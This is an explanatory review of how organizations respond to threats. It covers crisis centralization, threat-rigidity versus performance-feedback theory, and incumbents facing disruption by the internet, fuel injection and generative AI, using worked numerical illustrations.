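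The prediction that communication rises is almost the opposite of what the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts, which is that information is restricted. The two may apply to different situations. A fire brigade at a flood is dealing with a danger to other people, and its own budget and existence are usually safe, while the managers of a failing firm are under threat themselves. A brigade that expects an inquiry to blame it may become as guarded as those managers.

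Quarantelli meant his advice only for the emergency phase and for developed countries. He also dismissed examples in which strict command seemed to work, arguing that looser coordination might have worked much better. That is a fair point about any single case, but strict command might equally have worked better in disasters where loose coordination seemed to work. Finding out which works better would require comparing similar disasters under different command arrangements.

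### Three paradoxes of taking control

A centre that takes control still depends on the periphery for information. At Heizel, the Brussels municipal police tried nine times to warn the Gendarmerie, which was responsible for the section where the attack took place. Only three of the warnings reached the Gendarmerie commander at his headquarters. He had the authority to send help but knew less about the danger than the officers watching it.

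Taking more decisions can also leave the centre with less control. For example, a crisis team that can settle ten questions an hour can keep up if it receives eight. If it takes over seven more an hour that local officials used to settle, its backlog grows by five an hour. After six hours, 30 questions are waiting, and a new one will take three hours to reach the front of the queue. Many local officials will have acted by then, even if the rules require them to wait.

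In December 1975, South Moluccan activists had held a Dutch train for two days and killed two hostages when a second group seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans gave control of terrorist incidents to national and judicial authorities. But the ministers were so overloaded that they gave the mayor of Amsterdam, a former justice minister, a leading role in handling the consulate seizure.

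The public may also hold leaders responsible for events they cannot direct. The Belgian interior minister stayed in his apartment on the night of the Heizel disaster because he thought officials at the stadium were better placed to decide about the match. He promised to take responsibility for their decision. The press and parliament criticized him for seeming indifferent and showed little interest in whether he had been right to delegate. Other ministers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to be seen taking charge. A leader who wants to avoid blame may therefore centralize even when it does not help, or practice strategic evasion by insisting that the matter is someone else's responsibility.

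### The centralization dilemma since 1993

Central authority is still needed despite these problems. Somebody had to end the argument between the rescue teams in San Salvador. Heizel is evidence for both sides of the debate, because the Gendarmerie's own chain of command was too rigid, while the two police forces in the stadium had no common commander. Central control also matters when one local action could endanger everyone. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, local Soviet commanders improvised and shot down an American spy plane, which could have helped start a war that neither government wanted.

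Later research has extended the thesis to international organizations. In *International organisations and crisis management*, Olsson and Verbeek (2016) compared the World Health Organization during the SARS epidemic, the European Commission during the mad cow disease crisis and the United Nations during the humanitarian crisis in Africa's Great Lakes region. Greater time pressure gave the organizations more autonomy, but the legal framework in place before the crisis had no consistent effect. These findings support the role of time pressure in the 1993 model better than the role of existing structure. However, three cases are few, and autonomy is not the same as centralization, since an organization can gain freedom from its member states while its own field staff make most of the decisions.

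Such freedom can go beyond an organization's legal powers. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) applied the idea of emergency powers to the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union, and argued that all three had stretched the limits of their authority in large crises.

Bureaucracies have developed informal workarounds for routine crises, but *The Transboundary Crisis* warns that these may not emerge in time when the system under threat is spread too widely. The Dutch police commanders could call colleagues in the next town, but officials facing a financial crisis across several countries may have no obvious person to call.

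Capano and Toth (2024), in *Controversial issues in crisis management*, treat whether to centralize or decentralize authority as one of the field's unresolved questions. A single command centre can decide quickly and give the public a consistent message, but people outside it often hold the knowledge it needs. They point out that many critics of centralization still assume a strong centre will recognize the crisis, make the key decisions and coordinate everyone else.

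Capano and Toth propose "coordinated autonomy", in which local units act and improvise without waiting for orders, while the centre sets a common direction, monitors results, helps units in trouble and spreads methods that work. This requires capable local units, since an authority without trained staff can do little with its freedom. The idea is sensible, but it leaves open which decisions belong at which level, and Capano and Toth accept that the right balance depends on context. Some of the evidence they cite also concerns much slower problems, where governments have years to correct mistakes that would be disastrous in a two-day crisis. One study of 27 river basins, for example, found that those with several coordinated centres of authority adapted to climate change better than those with a single centre or a fragmented system.

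In *The temptation and danger of centralisation*, Roberts (2025) examines what happens after a crisis. He accepts that centralization is attractive because it promises faster decisions, a better overview and less confusion. But the Great Depression, the world wars, the Cold War and the struggle over civil rights each moved authority to Washington and the presidency, and the United States is now far more centralized than it was a century ago. The European Union has likewise responded to most of its recent crises by giving more authority to Brussels.

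Roberts argues that leaders at the centre become isolated from information over time and run short of time to think. Their orders pass through long chains of officials who may not carry them out, and if the centre stops working, the whole system suffers. He draws on the United States, India, China and the Soviet Union. All four are enormous, so their size could explain some of these problems, and he does not compare them with similar countries that stayed decentralized. He also considers federal systems seriously flawed.

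His argument leaves open whether centralizing was right at the time. Taking control of a flood response for a month may save lives even if keeping control for 30 years does harm, so the overall effect depends largely on whether the centre gives its new powers back. Sometimes it should keep them, as when the American federal government used its growing authority over civil rights against states that enforced racial segregation. Returning that authority in the 1970s would have put the same states back in charge.

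## Rigid or risk-seeking after losses: the dispute with performance-feedback theory

The threat-rigidity hypothesis implies that a firm in trouble will keep doing what it already does. Performance-feedback theory instead predicts that poor results make managers look for something new and accept more risk to get it. Researchers have found evidence for both. Much of the dispute is about whether managers see poor results as a gap they can close or as a step towards failure.

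### Poor results as a reason to search

Performance-feedback theory grew out of *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers look for results that are good enough, not the best possible. The aspiration level is the minimum result that managers consider good enough. They have little reason to change anything until results fall below that level. They then search for a remedy, starting close to the problem and widening the search only if that fails.

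The start of such a search can look just like rigidity. When Harrow Plastics offered the carmaker a discount, its managers may have been falling back on a habit or trying the nearest remedy first. If the discount fails, performance-feedback theory predicts a wider search, while threat-rigidity predicts a narrower one.

Managers can base their aspiration level on how similar firms are doing or on their own firm's past. Researchers usually model the second kind with an updating rule:

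A(t) = a × A(t−1) + (1 − a) × P(t−1)

Here A is the aspiration level, P is performance, t is the year, and a is the weight that managers give to their old aspiration. Suppose Harrow aimed for a 10% return on its assets last year and earned 6%. If a is 0.7, this year's aspiration is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6, or 8.8%. If Harrow keeps earning 6%, next year's aspiration will be 7.96%, and the shortfall will have shrunk from 4 points to about 2 without any improvement in returns. Managers can therefore get used to poor results and stop searching.

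Firms may get used to poor results quickly. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006), a study of Japanese shipbuilders, found that values of *a* between 0.1 and 0.3 fitted best. At 0.1, Harrow's aspiration would drop from 10% to 6.4% in one year.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a reason why managers below their aspiration level might also take more risks. It predicts that people avoid risk when they expect gains and seek it when they expect losses. Suppose Harrow can either accept a certain loss of $1 million or take an even chance of losing $2 million or nothing. Both options lose $1 million on average. But if the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in millions of dollars, losing $1 million causes 1 unit of pain and losing $2 million causes only about 1.41. The gamble then causes about 0.71 units on average,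 less than the certain loss.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky measured losses from the status quo, whereas Cyert and March measured shortfalls from an aspiration. A firm that aimed for 8.8% and earned 6% has made a profit. It faces a loss only if its managers treat the target as their reference point, which many researchers assume they do. *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* (Bromiley and Rau, 2022) criticizes how strategic management researchers have used the theory.

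Managers may also be cautious for two reasons. In the 1981 model, stress keeps threatened managers from thinking of risky alternatives. The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1987 that most people have a strong need for security, so after a bad result they are torn between recovering the loss and avoiding another one. To test whether threatened managers are unable or unwilling to take risks, researchers could give them a risky plan that is ready to use. If the managers had merely failed to think of it, they should be willing to try it.

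### Two points to watch

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compares how executives think about risk with what decision theory prescribes. March and Shapira concluded that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to critical performance targets, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. The managers interviewed thought risks were easier to justify when they were missing a target, as prospect theory predicts, but also when the firm had enough assets for them to feel in control of its future. A struggling firm is in the opposite situation.

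March and Shapira reconciled these views in 1992 with the shifting-focus model. It adds a survival point, the level of performance at which the firm fails. Managers focused on their target see a fall in performance as a bigger gap to close and take more risk. If their attention shifts to survival, they see the same fall as a step closer to failure and become cautious.

The model needs a rule for when attention shifts. Audia and Greve propose that managers watch whichever point is closer to current performance. Suppose Harrow's aspiration is 8.8% and its bank will call in its loans if the return falls below 4%:

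| Return | Distance below the aspiration level | Distance above the survival point | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | 4.0 | Some risk-taking |
| 7% | 1.8 | 3.0 | More risk-taking |
| 6% | 2.8 | 2.0 | Caution |
| 5% | 3.8 | 1.0 | More caution |

The switch comes at 6.4%, halfway between the two points, and more slack lowers it. If Harrow had enough cash to survive a return of 1%, the halfway point would be 4.9%, and its managers would respond to a 6% return by taking risks.

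When aspirations adjust, the rule implies that managers may start taking risks again even though the firm is no safer. If Harrow earns 6% for another year and its aspiration slips to 7.96%, the target is 1.96 points away and failure is still 2 points away, so the managers should turn their attention back to the target. Real managers are unlikely to shift their attention so mechanically.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers seldom know where managers think the survival point is. They can therefore explain boldness by saying that managers were focused on the target, and caution by saying that managers were focused on survival.

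Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, avoided this problem by testing the effect of attention in four randomized studies. In the first, people who focused on the target were more likely to choose a risky option when below it than when above it. This result supports the half of the model shared with performance-feedback theory.

### What struggling firms do

Audia and Greve reviewed the evidence and found only six studies showing that performance below the aspiration level affected how much risk firms took. Four suggested that worse performance led to more risk-taking, and two suggested that it led to less. Both findings of less risk-taking contradicted the researchers' predictions.

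One of the four, Ketchen and Palmer's (1999) *Strategic Responses to Poor Organizational Performance*, tested the two theories directly against each other. It used a regional sample of hospitals to examine whether poor performers changed their strategies, for example by offering different services, or relied on what they had done before. The results supported Cyert and March's theory but not threat-rigidity. However, Ketchen and Palmer counted a hospital as a poor performer if it had been below the industry average for two years running. A hospital can be below average for decades without anyone expecting it to close, so many of these managers may not have felt threatened.

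In *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, Wiseman and Bromiley (1996) studied 344 low-performing firms in 19 manufacturing industries. They found that as firms shrank their risk rose, that higher risk reduced their later performance, and that poor performance made them shrink further. Their results suggest that failing firms are more likely to be reckless than rigid, whereas earlier writers on decline had argued that shrinking firms give up risky activities such as innovation and suffer for it.

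The same study also contains evidence for threat-rigidity. The further a firm's expected performance fell below its aspirations, the less risk it took, which is why Audia and Greve count the study as one of the two exceptions. Shrinking, by contrast, apparently led firms to take more risk.

Wiseman and Bromiley measured risk as uncertainty about a firm's income, which managers do not fully control. Harrow's income became much harder to predict when the carmaker's letter arrived, before its managers had decided anything. Some of the extra risk in shrinking firms may likewise come from their customers and lenders.

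Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, tested the shifting-focus model with data on firms, and one result counts against it. Poorly performing firms showed more risk as they neared bankruptcy, which is when the model predicts they should be most cautious.

The owners of a nearly bankrupt firm may have a financial reason to gamble. Suppose a firm owes $10 million and has assets of $9 million. If it closes now, the lenders take everything. A project with an even chance of turning the assets into $12 million or $5 million would lower their expected value to $8.5 million. But the owners would still gain from trying it, because they would receive $2 million if it succeeded and be no worse off than if the firm had closed if it failed. This incentive weakens if the managers would lose their own savings or reputations, and it is mostly absent in a public agency, which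 has no shareholders.

How risky a change is also seems to matter. Audia and Greve describe two earlier studies by Greve. In one, radio stations were more likely to change their formats after poor performance, but the effect disappeared for the riskiest kinds of change. In the other, shipbuilders with poor results spent more on research and development but were no more likely to launch innovations. Managers below their target may be willing to search for an answer but hesitate to risk the firm on what they find.

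### Eleven shipbuilders

Audia and Greve thought that size might explain the conflicting results, because a large firm can absorb a bad year that may put a small one out of business. They followed 11 publicly listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, for a total of 178 yearly observations. The smallest firm had about 540 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had about 78,000.

Audia and Greve treated factory expansion as the risky decision because a firm that expanded at the wrong time could not easily reverse the expansion. Demand for ships fluctuates widely, a shipyard's equipment is specialized and hard to move, and these firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. Audia and Greve measured the growth of each firm's machinery and also built a broader measure that included other property and the number of workers.

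When return on equity fell below a firm's own past standard, small firms cut back on machinery and large ones bought more. For a shortfall of 10 percentage points, the estimates imply that the smallest firm would own about 7% less machinery than if it had met the standard, and the largest about 31% more. The response switches from cutting to buying at roughly 1,600 employees. On the broader measure, it switches somewhere between 4,000 and 7,000, depending on how performance is measured. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small and large firms respond differently than it is for any particular size at which the response changes.

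The evidence that small firms become cautious is also stronger than the evidence that large ones become bold. When Audia and Greve combined the broader measure with return on assets, the largest firm's response to poor performance was not statistically significant. Large firms were also slower to expand at any level of performance, which fits the idea that layers of approval make them inert. With only 11 firms, one or two unusual companies could strongly influence the pattern.

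Doing worse than other shipbuilders had no clear effect. The managers seem to have judged their results against their own firm's past, perhaps because the shipyards were too different to compare.

Audia and Greve call the small firms' behaviour threat rigidity, but it could equally be good judgement. The result held after they took cash flow into account, so small firms were not cautious simply because they had run out of money. However, they also found that expansion increased debt and interest burden in small firms but not in large ones, so a manager who calmly consulted the whole firm might also have decided not to expand. Like most field studies, this one did not measure information or control.

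Threat-rigidity and performance-feedback theory can both be right about the same firm, because a risky response can also be a familiar one. Expansion may be familiar to a shipbuilder, as a better carburetor was to a carburetor maker. If Harrow borrows heavily to buy more of its usual moulding machines, its managers are taking a risk and repeating a familiar response. If they sell one of the plants and rent it back to raise cash, they may be doing something new that makes the firm safer.

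Shimizu (2007), in *Prospect theory, behavioral theory, and the threat-rigidity thesis*, reached a compatible result for a different decision, whether to sell a business the firm had bought. None of prospect theory, Cyert and March's theory, or threat-rigidity could explain the pattern alone.

### The average response

Two meta-analyses suggest that no single response to poor performance dominates. One, *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019), combined 263 effects from 156 studies and found averages between −0.106 and 0.055 for different kinds of performance and response. If these are correlations, as is usual in such work, even the strongest accounts for only about 1% of the variation in what firms do.

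Firms may be reacting to their results even when the average response is close to zero. If half the firms raise their investment by 10% after a bad year and the other half cut it by 10%, the average change is zero although every firm has reacted. Something similar happened with the shipbuilders' machinery, where poor performance had a significant effect only once Audia and Greve separated the firms by size.

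Verver and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether performance was above or below the aspiration level, which measure and standard of performance a study used, and whether it examined search or actual change. It also depended on the firm's age, ownership and industry. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a meta-analysis of 113 studies, likewise suggests that differences in conditions and type of action can largely explain the conflicting results.

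With so many possible influences, though, some combination will fit almost any set of past results. Researchers would learn more by predicting in advance which firms will become bolder and which more cautious, as Audia and Greve did.

### Innovation under threat: two experiments

Studies of firms cannot easily show whether a threat itself makes people avoid new ideas. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, tested this in two online experiments with 150 Americans each. Participants read six scenarios, each about a company in a different industry affected by a change in law, demand or competition. Every scenario had a threatening and a promising version, and each participant read three threatening and three promising ones. They then decided whether the company should adopt a particular innovation.

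In the first experiment, participants chose to innovate in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities. In the second, the figures were 58% and 77%. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction threat-rigidity predicts. Still, participants chose to innovate in most of the threats, so "rigid" is a strong word for their decisions.

The scenarios had no neutral version, so the gap could mean that threats discourage innovation, that opportunities encourage it, or both. The innovation may also have been a better investment in the promising version, since a new product is usually worth more in a growing market than in a shrinking one. A participant who noticed this would innovate less under threat without being biased.

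Zürn and colleagues tried to explain why the risk-seeking that prospect theory predicts did not lead people to innovate more under threat. They argued that a threat makes the company's future uncertain whatever it does, so innovation accounts for a smaller share of the total uncertainty and seems less risky by comparison. People who want risk under threat would then have less reason to innovate.

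Suppose uncertainty about an opportunity has a variance (a measure of how widely outcomes may spread) of 4, and uncertainty about an innovation also has a variance of 4. The innovation then contributes half of the total variance. If the company instead faces a threat with a variance of 12, the innovation contributes only a quarter. But the total is still 12 if the company does nothing and 16 if it innovates, because innovating adds the risk of failure to the threat. On these assumptions, innovating is always the riskier choice, so a person who wants risk should still choose it.

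When Zürn and colleagues asked which choice had the more uncertain outcome, participants picked innovation in 74% of the opportunities and 66% of the threats. The drop supports the objection that a threat changes how people see the risk. Even under threat, however, most participants thought innovation was the riskier choice, so a taste for risk should have pushed them towards innovating. The change in perception could weaken that push, but it cannot by itself explain why they innovated less under threat.

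The second experiment tested whether regret explains the effect of threat. Before deciding, participants rated how much they would regret innovating and failing. They expected more regret under threat, and those who expected more regret were less likely to innovate. However, taking regret into account reduced the estimated effect of threat only from −0.926 to −0.901, or by about 3%, so almost all of the effect must have another explanation. Zürn and colleagues did not ask how much participants would regret doing nothing and losing the business, which might be just as painful to imagine.

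The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so their jobs and savings were not at risk. The experiments still help distinguish inability from unwillingness, because everyone received an innovation that was ready to use and did not have to think of it, find information about it or persuade a boss to listen. If threat did reduce innovation here, it made people less willing to take a new option, as Lopes's account suggests.

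### What decides the direction

Distance from failure probably matters, but its effect varies among firms. The small shipbuilders became more cautious as their results worsened, while Miller and Chen's firms took more risks as they neared bankruptcy. Managers may grow more cautious while they still have something to save, then gamble once they have nothing left to lose. Their behavior would then switch twice, rather than once as in the Harrow example. This is a guess, because no study described here follows the same firms through both switches.

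Slack should move a firm's survival point further away and so make its managers bolder. Asija and Ringov's result for financial slack fits this, but other results fit less well. Greve (2003) found that slack had no effect on how fast Japanese shipbuilders expanded their production assets. In Wiseman and Bromiley's declining firms, recoverable slack, measured by overheads relative to sales, was associated with less risk, while potential slack, measured by debt relative to equity, was associated with more. There is little reason to expect all slack to have the same effect, because a firm can spend cash on an experiment right away but has to cut an overstaffed head office before it can use the money saved.

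Size seems to help mainly because large firms have more resources. Size alone could be misleading, since a large firm with heavy debts may be closer to failure than a small one with none.

Perceived control may explain cases that resources do not. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, argue that prospect theory applies when managers expect to lose resources, and threat-rigidity when they expect to lose control. If the carmaker tells Harrow that it will stay for a 10% lower price, the managers would lose money but can choose how to respond, and they may risk using cheaper materials. If the carmaker says only that it is reviewing its suppliers, they do not know what would make it stay, and they are more likely to keep to familiar methods.

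*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, the 2001 study by Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber that separated the two kinds of threat, supports this approach. In practice, the two kinds often occur together. George and colleagues report correlations of .50 to .56 between managers' ratings of the resource and control sides of an event, so the two ratings share about a quarter to a third of their variation. Many managers will therefore have reasons to be both bold and cautious. George and colleagues also accept that when the possible loss and the uncertainty are both extreme, people facing a loss of resources will behave much as threat-rigidity theory predicts.

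Control within the firm may also matter. Singh (1986), in *Performance, Slack, and Risk Taking in Organizational Decision Making*, proposed that poor performance directly increases risk-taking but indirectly reduces it by leaving the firm with less slack and less decentralization. At Harrow, the chief executive may become more willing to take risks just as her new $5,000 spending limit stops the plant managers from taking any. Whether the firm takes more risk overall depends on whether its risky projects usually come from the top or from the plants.

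Whether a firm becomes rigid or takes more risks after losses may also depend on who makes the decisions. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of 205 studies, found that decision-makers' job experience and expertise in their field influenced how organizations responded to performance below their aspirations. Pay and incentives mattered only when performance was above aspirations. If a threat moves decisions from engineers to a finance director, the firm's response could change even if nobody's appetite for risk has.

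## Incumbent firms facing disruptive technology: resource rigidity and routine rigidity

A firm can spend heavily on a new technology and still fail to adapt to it. According to London Business School, Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975 and put billions of dollars into digital technologies, but then concentrated on selling ever better film to its most sophisticated customers. A researcher who looked only at this spending would have called the company adaptable.

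Clark Gilbert's 2005 article *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* separates two ways an incumbent, or established firm, can fail to change. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where the firm invests its money, people and attention, while routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those resources. Gilbert argued that threat reduces resource rigidity but worsens routine rigidity. If he is right, performance-feedback theory and the threat-rigidity hypothesis may each describe part of how the same threatened firm behaves.

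### Eight newspapers and the internet

Gilbert studied how eight newspapers, owned by four companies, responded to the rise of digital media. He drew on 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and 24 events he observed, so he did not have to rely only on managers' memories.

Before the managers felt threatened, proposals for online ventures usually stalled for two years or more. Once the managers felt threatened, spending on the ventures rose to between three and five times its earlier level, and the online staff grew several-fold.

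A threat can lead managers to invest without making them panic. Suppose a newspaper's website would cost $1 million a year and bring in $600,000 from new advertisers. Managers who think print advertising will hold up will expect the website to lose $400,000 and reject it. If they come to believe that $3 million of job advertisements will leave the printed paper, and that the website could keep a quarter of them, they will count another $750,000 in revenue. The website would then leave the company $350,000 better off than doing nothing.

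The threat also changed how the newspapers ran their ventures. Gilbert identified three behaviours that made routines more rigid: managers centralized authority, experimented less, and focused on the resources they already had.

An imaginary newspaper, the Millbrook Courier, shows how these behaviours might fit together. In 1996 five people run its website on $400,000 a year. They try a restaurant guide and a discussion forum, and drop whatever readers ignore. Two years later the publisher learns that employers are moving their job advertisements online, and she raises the budget to $1.6 million. With that much at stake, she and the print advertising director start approving every new feature. They want a complete plan before they spend anything, so the staff stop experimenting and spend a year building one large site. The publisher and the director know print best, so they fill the site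 with that day's articles and have the print sales team offer web advertisements as an extra. The bigger site still works like the printed paper, and employers continue to leave for a rival site where people can search for jobs by salary.

Gilbert's evidence covers more of the 1981 model than most field studies do, because he studied how authority over the ventures changed instead of inferring it. The contraction of authority he described is a clear case of constriction of control. The focus on existing resources resembles a well-learned response, although posting articles on a website was new for a newspaper.

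The cause of the contraction is less certain. A company that has quadrupled a venture's budget will probably want senior managers to supervise it, whether or not they feel threatened. To separate the effect of threat from the effect of spending, a researcher would need ventures that received just as much money from managers who saw the internet as an opportunity. Some newspapers might also have spent more even if they had felt safe, because investors in the late 1990s were enthusiastic about almost anything online.

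### Putting the new business somewhere else

Gilbert's remedy was to put the online business in a separate unit. The parent company's managers could then keep funding the venture because they saw the internet as a threat, while the people running the venture treated the internet as an opportunity. Newspapers were more likely to set up the venture separately when people from outside the newspaper helped decide, at the start, how to respond.

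If the Courier did this, the new unit could hire its own sales staff and look for employers who had never advertised in print. It could also drop a failed feature without asking the publisher.

The evidence for separating a newspaper's website from its newsroom comes from companies that chose to do so. A newspaper willing to listen to outsiders may have been more flexible to begin with, and might have done well even with the website in the newsroom. Gilbert's own theory also suggests that funding for a separate website may not last. A parent company that pays because it feels threatened may stop when print advertising has a good year, even though the internet is as dangerous as before.

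### Losses, gains and control

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to apply Gilbert's account to other industries. They followed companies in German book retailing and European mobile telecommunications over long periods and found cases that did not fit. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest from Graf-Vlachy's business school, explains that Gilbert had treated the perception of threat as both necessary and sufficient to release resources, but in the new cases it was neither.

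König and colleagues therefore split the perception of threat into two parts: whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and how much control they think they have. Their revised account of investment is:

| What managers expect | Perceived control | Investment in the new business |
|---|---|---|
| An imminent loss | Low | Stays low, and routines may harden |
| An imminent loss | Moderate | Rises |
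| An imminent loss | High | Stays low |
| A gain on an issue they consider especially relevant | High | Can rise |

König and colleagues did not find that more perceived control is always better. A bookseller, for example, has no reason to pay for a website if she thinks online shops will ruin her whatever she does, and no reason to pay for one yet if she is sure she can win her customers back whenever she likes. She expects the money to make a difference only if her sense of control is between these extremes.

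The finding also exposes a problem in Gilbert's concept of threat, which combined likely loss with lack of control. According to the replication, managers who feel they have very little control do not release money. The newspaper managers who raised their online budgets so sharply may therefore have felt more in control than Gilbert's definition implies. George and colleagues had similarly separated loss of resources from loss of control in 2006.

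In Gilbert's account, the threatened newspaper spends more and its routines become more rigid. The replication by König and colleagues found that routines can also become more rigid because a firm spends too little. A bookseller who won't pay for a warehouse or new software has to run her online shop with the staff and systems of her physical shops.

They supported the separate venture, but for a slightly different reason. People in a separate unit develop their own identity, which makes them see the new technology as a gain they can control. ESCP describes a spirit of autonomy that encourages experiments. The unit's independence therefore does more than in Gilbert's account, since it can change how people see the technology as well as shield those who already like it.

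FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's study and records the outcome as mixed, which seems fair. The revised theory still needs a test on new companies, because König and colleagues developed it from the same cases that had contradicted the old one. The condition of "moderate" control is also so flexible that if a firm expects a loss and does nothing, a researcher can say afterwards that its managers felt either too helpless or too secure.

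ESCP advises managers to present the change as a loss or a gain, whichever encourages investment, while managing how much control people feel they have. This is difficult because a chief executive who wants a bigger budget for the new business may describe the danger so vividly that the board concludes nothing can be done.

### Carburetor makers and the last gasp

The newspapers Gilbert studied put their new money into the new technology, but a threatened firm can also spend it on improving the old one. Carburetor makers did this when electronic fuel injection, a new way of delivering fuel to a car's engine, began to replace their product. This produced a burst of improvement that Furr and Snow called a last gasp.

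Their later article, *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* (2024), looks more closely at what the industry's manufacturers did from 1979 to 1992. Some followed an extension strategy and kept improving the carburetor. Others followed a bridging strategy and built hybrids that combined a carburetor with parts of the new system. These strategies improved the products, delayed the switch to fuel injection and helped many of the firms survive.

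According to *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, Furr and Snow's own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the improvements slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25%, or one year. About 18% of car models kept their carburetors for an extra year, which would mean another 900,000 carburetors in a market of 5 million cars spread evenly across the models.

Firms that extended the carburetor improved it faster than they had before fuel injection arrived, but ended up selling to a smaller and more specialized group of customers. Firms that built hybrids improved their traditional carburetors more slowly, but could adjust to fuel injection more cheaply and were more likely to survive the change.

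Part of the last gasp may have come from the old technology's retreat from markets where it performed poorly, rather than from improvement. The business scholar Rita McGrath, summarizing a 2008 article by Snow, explains that the markets where an old technology performs worst are usually the first to abandon it. Suppose carburetors score 60 out of 100 in half of all car models and 80 in the other half, for an average of 70. If the first half switches to fuel injection, the average rises to 80 without any change in the remaining carburetors. Retreat can also lead to real progress, because a firm with fewer markets can concentrate on them. Snow also identified borrowing from the new technology as a source of improvement. He did not find that managers had simply invested urgently in the old product, which was the usual explanation.

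When a firm loses the low end of its market, managers can easily mistake improved results for long-term health. McGrath gives the example of large integrated steel mills, which lost the cheap end of the market to smaller "mini-mills". Their results improved because they were now selling mostly higher-margin steel, but the whole industry later went through a massive restructuring.

The carburetor makers' extension strategy looks like resource rigidity by Gilbert's definition, because the money stayed in the old technology. It may still have been a good decision. In CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?*, the business scholar Mary Tripsas points out that an old product often has attractive profit margins. A company that expects to close a product line in ten years can reasonably earn what it can until then. Rigidity becomes harmful if the firm needs skills for the next technology and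 isn't acquiring them.

Firms can acquire those skills by building hybrids. In *Intergenerational Hybrids* (2015), Furr and Snow found that firms that did so gained knowledge from fuel injection that they could use in the existing generation of products. Firms with better hybrids also made better fuel-injection products later. This is reasonable evidence of adaptation, because a firm that was only defending its old product would have had little to carry over. But companies with good electronics engineers might have made better products of both kinds anyway, so the quality of their hybrids may partly reflect skills they already had.

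Suarez, Utterback and colleagues (2018), in *The Hybrid Trap*, are much more critical of hybrids. They argue that mature companies often lack the resolve to commit to a new technology even when customers are ready for it, and so develop watered-down products that leave them exposed to new competitors. A hybrid can fit either description. At Harrow Plastics, engineers might mix some recycled material into the usual plastic. This prepares the firm for the carmaker's next specification if they use the mixture to learn how recycled material behaves, but not if they add just enough to put a green label on the old part.

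Timing may decide which of these views is right, although the evidence on timing also conflicts. *Blocking and Bridging*, a study of when hybrids help or hinder, concludes that a firm has to introduce its hybrid early, whether it wants to block the new technology or cross over to it. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies*, Furr praises the chip maker Intel for waiting. A rival processor design appeared in 1984, and Intel responded 11 years later with a hybrid that kept its older design in use for decades. However, Intel is only one famous success, and firms that waited as long and disappeared are probably less likely to be cited as examples.

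Furr also warns that hindsight makes hybrids look worse than they were. Once a new technology has succeeded, every half-measure looks like reluctance, but at the time nobody knew whether it would succeed. The same applies to extending an old technology. Turbine-powered cars once attracted excitement, and a company that had abandoned ordinary engines for them would have made a serious mistake.

None of this research directly measured whether the carburetor makers' managers felt threatened, or who made the decisions. It is good evidence that incumbents can innovate when a new technology endangers them, but weaker evidence about how threat affects authority and information inside a firm.

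### Incumbents and generative AI

Researchers have begun to study how companies respond to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. At first most companies discussed it as an opportunity. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate responses to generative AI*, studied what managers told investors in conference calls after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and found that most of the discussion was positive. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, the study covered 6,163 calls by 2,015 firms, and the share of calls that mentioned the technology rose from 0.34% just before the release to 9.25% soon after.

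*AI risk dominates calls as investors dump stocks* (Msika and Heubeck, 2026) later reported that mentions of AI disruption on such calls had almost doubled in one quarter. Investors were selling shares in any company that seemed vulnerable, although AI had not yet noticeably reduced earnings forecasts. Managers have good reason to sound confident to those investors, so the calls are a poor guide to whether managers privately expect a gain or a loss.

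News publishers, which Gilbert studied, have been more openly worried. Fortune (2025), itself a news publisher, called AI a "potentially existential threat" because people who read an AI summary seldom click through to the original article. In a speech published by the Reuters Institute, New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger described the danger as a loss, accusing AI companies of using journalism to build products that replace it.

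Publishers also acted before most of the loss arrived. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found that about 80% of the top publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, starting in mid-2023. The publishers' traffic did not clearly fall until after August 2024, when it dropped by about 13% relative to leading retail websites. The blocking was therefore mainly a response to a threat, like the research cuts that Asija and Ringov studied.

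This response may also have hurt the publishers. Zhao and Berman compared large publishers that had blocked the crawlers with others that had not yet blocked them, and estimated that blocking reduced total visits by 23%. Some of the lost visits would have come from crawlers, but visits by people also fell by 14% in a separate panel of American households.

That second figure is surprisingly large. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT supplied only a negligible share of visits to news sites, so losing all of those visits should have had little effect on a publisher's traffic. Perhaps blocking reduced readership indirectly. Or the publishers that blocked first may already have been about to lose readers, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes that decline to blocking. Among smaller sites, the effect varied with size.

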